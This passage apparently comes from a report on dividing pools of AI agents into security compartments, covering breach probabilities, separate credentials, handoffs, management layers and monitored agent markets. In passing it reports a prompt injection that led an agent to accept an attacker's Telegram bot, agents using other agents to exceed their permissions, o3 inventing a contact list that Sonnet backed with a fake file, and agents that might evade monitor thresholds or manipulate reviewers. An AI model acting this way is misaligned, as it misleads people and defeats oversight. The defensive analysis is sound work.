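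## Dividing a pool into compartments

OpenAI could have kept all its agents under one team and still given each its own copy of the package repository. That would have been a small example of dividing a pool into compartments, a middle option between one open pool and many independent operators. A single owner keeps the security staff, the logs and the power to stop every agent, but each compartment has its own credentials and permissions and only a few links to the rest. An intruder who gets into one compartment therefore has to break in again to reach the next.

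### Ten compartments instead of one

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an owner runs 1,000 agents in one open pool. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that an intruder breaks in and an independent 1 per cent chance that somebody exploits a flaw common to all the agents, such as a weakness in their model. The owner loses every agent in either case, so the yearly chance of losing everything is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), or about 6 per cent.

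Now the owner splits the pool into ten compartments of 100 agents, each with its own independent 5 per cent chance of a break-in. The owner loses everything only through the common flaw or through ten separate break-ins in the same year. The chance of ten break-ins is 0.05^10, about one in ten trillion, so the chance of losing everything is almost exactly 1 per cent. But the owner has ten places to defend, and the chance of losing at least one compartment is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95^10), or about 41 per cent. The average loss is the same as before, because each agent still has about a 6 per cent chance of being lost.

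| Compartments | Chance of losing every agent | Chance of losing some agents | Average loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 60 agents |
| 2 | 1.2% | 11% | 60 agents |
| 10 | 1% | 41% | 60 agents |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 60 agents |

The first wall accounts for most of the reduction in the chance of losing every agent. The common flaw keeps that chance from falling below 1 per cent, however many compartments the owner adds. Further walls still reduce the chance of losing at least half the agents, from about 11 per cent with two compartments to 1 per cent with ten.

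The owner can lower the floor only by making the common flaw less likely, and halving the chance of that flaw halves the chance of a total loss. If the owner instead halves the chance of a break-in at each compartment, the average loss falls from 60 agents to 35, but the floor does not change.

Ten compartments may also be harder to guard than one pool, since the same team must maintain ten sets of rules. If each compartment's chance of a break-in rises to 10 per cent, the average loss rises to 109 agents a year and the chance of losing some agents to 65 per cent, while the chance of losing everything stays at 1 per cent. Division is then worthwhile only if large incidents do disproportionate harm. If harm is measured as x^a, as in the earlier comparison of pools and scattered operators, compartments are better than one pool when a is above about 1.4, which means that doubling the size of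 an incident multiplies the harm by more than about 2.6.

### Credentials and permissions

If each compartment has its own keys, a thief who steals one set can't log in as agents in other compartments. According to Reid and colleagues, investigators also can't trace an action to a responsible person when several people's agents share a login.

*Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source agent platform that takes this separation further. The platform gives each agent its own cryptographic identity at startup and restricts the agent to the services it needs. The agent's tools run in separate containers (sealed-off software environments), and each secret goes only to the container that uses it. The container that drives the model never receives any secrets, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them.

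A vault can do a similar job. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates a system in which an agent names the service it wants and the vault handles the login. The agent completed its calls without holding a reusable key, and unrelated sites received none. The tests used only the researchers' own account and read-only requests, so they showed that the mechanism works but not how well it would withstand a skilled attacker.

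A hijacked agent can still ask the vault to do something harmful even if it never sees the key, but narrow permissions limit what it can ask for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent's blast radius to include every file, network route and key it can use, and any other service that will act for it. It recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the abilities its current task requires, and only while the task requires them.

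Instructions in a prompt are no substitute for enforced boundaries. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) argues that the system's structure should enforce boundaries, including those between agents. Warnings worked well against spreading ideologies in the experiments described earlier, but they depend on the agent heeding them, while withholding a permission blocks an action even if the agent ignores every warning.

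Changes to an agent's permissions also have to take effect while it is working. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The software should check the agent's authority at every important step. When one agent delegates work to another, it should pass on fewer permissions than it has.

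### Storage, channels and models

Limiting shared storage is useful because agents can pick up problems from what other agents leave there. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that keeps a separate conversation history, memory and record of information flows for each user. Its designers argue that this prevents one user's actions from affecting another user's agents. However, the protection doesn't extend outside the system. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also had private memories, but they still infected one another through their users' files.

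Compartments usually need some contact to be useful, but the owner can limit what passes between them. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which one agent fills in a form for the next instead of writing to it freely. An agent that sorts insurance claims might pass on a claim number, a date and an amount, and software can reject anything else. This leaves little room for a planted instruction. The form also catches honest mistakes, because an agent that receives a travel request with no departure airport can ask for one.

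Using different model families in different compartments is the main way to reduce the risk that a shared flaw brings down every compartment. Suppose that five of the ten compartments run on one model and five on another, and that each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. The chance of losing all ten to flaws falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but the owner now has about a 2 per cent chance of losing half the agents.

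Real models are probably not that independent, since models from different developers share some weaknesses. A mixture of models failed to stop a false belief from spreading in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people kept telling them it wasn't real. Reid and colleagues conclude that diversity can weaken a cascade without preventing it. A label showing who created the file, and from what evidence, would have helped agents tell it from a real record.

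### Links that reconnect the compartments

The ten-compartment example assumed that no intruder could get from one compartment to another. If one in ten intruders who enter a compartment can go on to reach all the others, the chance of a total loss returns to almost 6 per cent. The average loss rises to about 100 agents, well above that of the undivided pool, because the attacker has ten places to start from. Dividing the pool therefore makes a total loss less likely only if the walls between compartments stop more than about nine intruders in ten.

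An agent can get around the limits on its own access by asking another agent to act for it. If it lacks permission to read the payroll, it can send a request to an agent that has permission, and the second agent may comply because it mistakes the request for a legitimate instruction. Security specialists call the second agent a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues think language models are particularly prone to this mistake because developers don't generally train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. The receiving agent should check each request against the permissions of the person it ultimately works for.

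Agents can also build links that nobody planned. The security firm Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an agent add a new chat connection, and the agent then accepted messages from an attacker's Telegram bot. A list of approved services, enforced by software outside the agent, would block this. Customers can add links too. If they start sending their own agents to a company's service desk, the company's pool includes agents it has never tested, though the company may still believe it controls them all.

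Compartments can be linked by shared dependencies as well as by channels. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* warns that systems diversified "on paper" may still rely on one model, cloud or orchestration layer (the software that coordinates the agents). *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in American critical infrastructure, points out that AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, while the data centres that run AI need electricity from the grid. Two compartments in different buildings could therefore fail together in a power cut, and if some of their agents help to run the grid, a mistake in one compartment could cause the power cut.

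### The management layer

Somebody has to set up the compartments, issue their keys and stop the agents in an emergency, and whoever can do that can reach every compartment. If the management system in the example has its own 2 per cent yearly chance of a break-in, the chance of a total loss triples to about 3 per cent. A vault that holds every compartment's keys adds the same kind of risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* extends separation to the services that issue credentials, which here would mean a separate vault for each compartment.

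Dividing administrative authority reduces the danger from a stolen account. Suppose changing every agent's instructions requires two administrators' approval, and an intruder has an independent 2 per cent chance of taking over each administrator's account. The chance of taking over both is 0.04 per cent. The rule would also make it harder for one employee to redirect the agents, as happened with Grok. It wouldn't restrain the company's leaders, who can give orders to both administrators.

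The emergency stop needs a different rule, because agents could do a lot of damage while one administrator waited for another's approval. If either administrator can stop the agents alone, someone who steals one administrator's account can cause an outage but can't take control. Whether this is the right balance depends on what the agents do, since an outage matters less for shopping agents than for agents that run a hospital's systems.

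A few agents can be nearly as powerful as administrators. In the naming game described earlier, agents at the hubs had the most influence. An owner with a limited budget should therefore give the most connected agents the narrowest permissions and most closely inspect what they send.

The most connected agent is often an orchestrator, which splits a job into parts and assigns them to other agents. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for building AI systems from many agents with deliberately limited abilities. For example, no agent would have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and no agent would approve an action it had proposed. They acknowledge that an orchestrator with unrestricted information and authority would recreate the single powerful system they want to avoid. Their remedies include limiting the kinds of work an orchestrator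 may assign and using several independent orchestrators that check one another. Both seem sensible, though each extra orchestrator is another agent to protect.

### Pools with more than one owner

An organisation can impose these measures only on agents it controls. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments into three settings by the rules that any two agents in them are certain to share.

| Setting | Who sets the rules | How compartments can work |
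|---|---|---|
| **Singular governance** | One organisation, which runs every agent | The owner can build or move any wall, and shut down any agent along with the agents it created |
| **Federated governance** | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform that hosts their agents | Each organisation limits its own agents, while the platform limits the channels between them |
| **Open environment** | Nobody | Each organisation can guard only its own agents and has to treat all others as possibly hostile |

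A company's own help-desk agents are in the first setting, and agents in an online marketplace are in the second. An agent that deals with strangers across the internet is in the third, where no operator can halt a cascade that crosses several platforms. Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation chooses its setting when it decides where to deploy. A firm unable to protect its agents in an open environment can keep them in a governed marketplace or restrict them to a narrow task with few tools.

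In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, develop a much more elaborate plan for many agents with different owners. They start from the possibility that agents with complementary skills could together amount to a general intelligence, even if no single agent does. They want such agents to trade services inside sandboxed markets, where monitored gates control everything that enters or leaves.

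Firewalls would divide the market into smaller sub-markets. An agent in the sub-market for running code could call an agent in the sub-market for data only through a slow, closely watched gateway. Each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and records it could use. Its identity would be tied to a legal owner, and it might have to put down a deposit that it would forfeit for malicious or negligent work.

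The market would also have circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. If the agents in one sub-market suddenly began trading much faster, the system could first raise their costs or slow them down. In an emergency, it could pause all non-essential activity. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some triggers secret, because capable agents would probably learn to stay just below a known threshold. They would also prevent any one owner or group of agents from accumulating too much computing power or influence, a risk that separating agents doesn't address.

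The plan has weaknesses, most of which Tomašev and colleagues identify themselves. Agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so could also let something dangerous out. The researchers call this tension the leakage problem. Human reviewers at the gates might get more requests than they can check, or agents might manipulate them. The market also needs some central enforcement, and anyone who captured it could switch off the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

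Its layers of defence would be robust only if they failed for largely unrelated reasons, the same assumption that made ten simultaneous break-ins so unlikely in the example. If the trading agents, the AI judges that assess their work, and the monitors all ran on one model, a single flaw could defeat several layers at once.

### What division costs

Agents often work together because each has something another needs, and compartments hinder that exchange. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an account of a year of agent deployments inside one organisation, in which broad permissions let small mistakes do great damage, but overly narrow ones left agents making decisions with incomplete information. An agent investigating why a software release failed, for instance, may need logs from several systems.

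More compartments also mean more handoffs, where agents already make many of their mistakes. In one study cited by Reid and colleagues, about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. Hyland and colleagues accept that communication and duplicated work can outweigh the savings from using specialised agents. A single agent may do better at long chains of reasoning or tasks that require the full context, and open-ended research is hard to divide.

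Walls between compartments can also block useful messages. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate's warning prevented most of the cheating, but such a warning can't help agents in other compartments unless the common security team passes it on.

The drawbacks of separating agents vary widely. Personal shopping agents that work for different people have little reason to communicate, so separating them has almost no drawbacks. Coding agents that work on the same program would lose much more, and their owner might do better to isolate the team as a whole and limit what it can reach.

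### Little evidence from working systems

Hardly anyone has measured how well compartments protect agents in everyday use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* bases its case for containment on two practitioners' anecdotes, and Tomašev and colleagues note that many of their measures still need development. Companies seldom publish failures they catch and contain themselves, so public records consist mostly of dramatic failures. Without better records, an owner can't tell whether one intruder in ten gets through a wall or one in a thousand, and the example showed how much that rate matters.

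Pendleton and colleagues argue against delaying safeguards. They see the adoption of AI as following the same pattern as American utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since, but with higher stakes. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when something goes wrong. Safeguards will also become harder and more expensive to add once critical services depend on AI.

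That argument is stronger for some measures than for others. Separate credentials rely on existing identity standards and would be useful under almost any later design. A sandboxed market with secret triggers is a much larger commitment, and nobody has tried one at scale, so it makes sense to begin with small, narrow markets, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest.

Owners can also collect some of the missing evidence themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends regular restoration drills, with tested backup models or manual procedures ready to take over. It treats restarting a system and being able to trust its decisions as separate goals. During a drill, an owner could cut off one compartment, see which supposedly independent services stop working, and measure how long it takes to confirm that the restored agents behave correctly.
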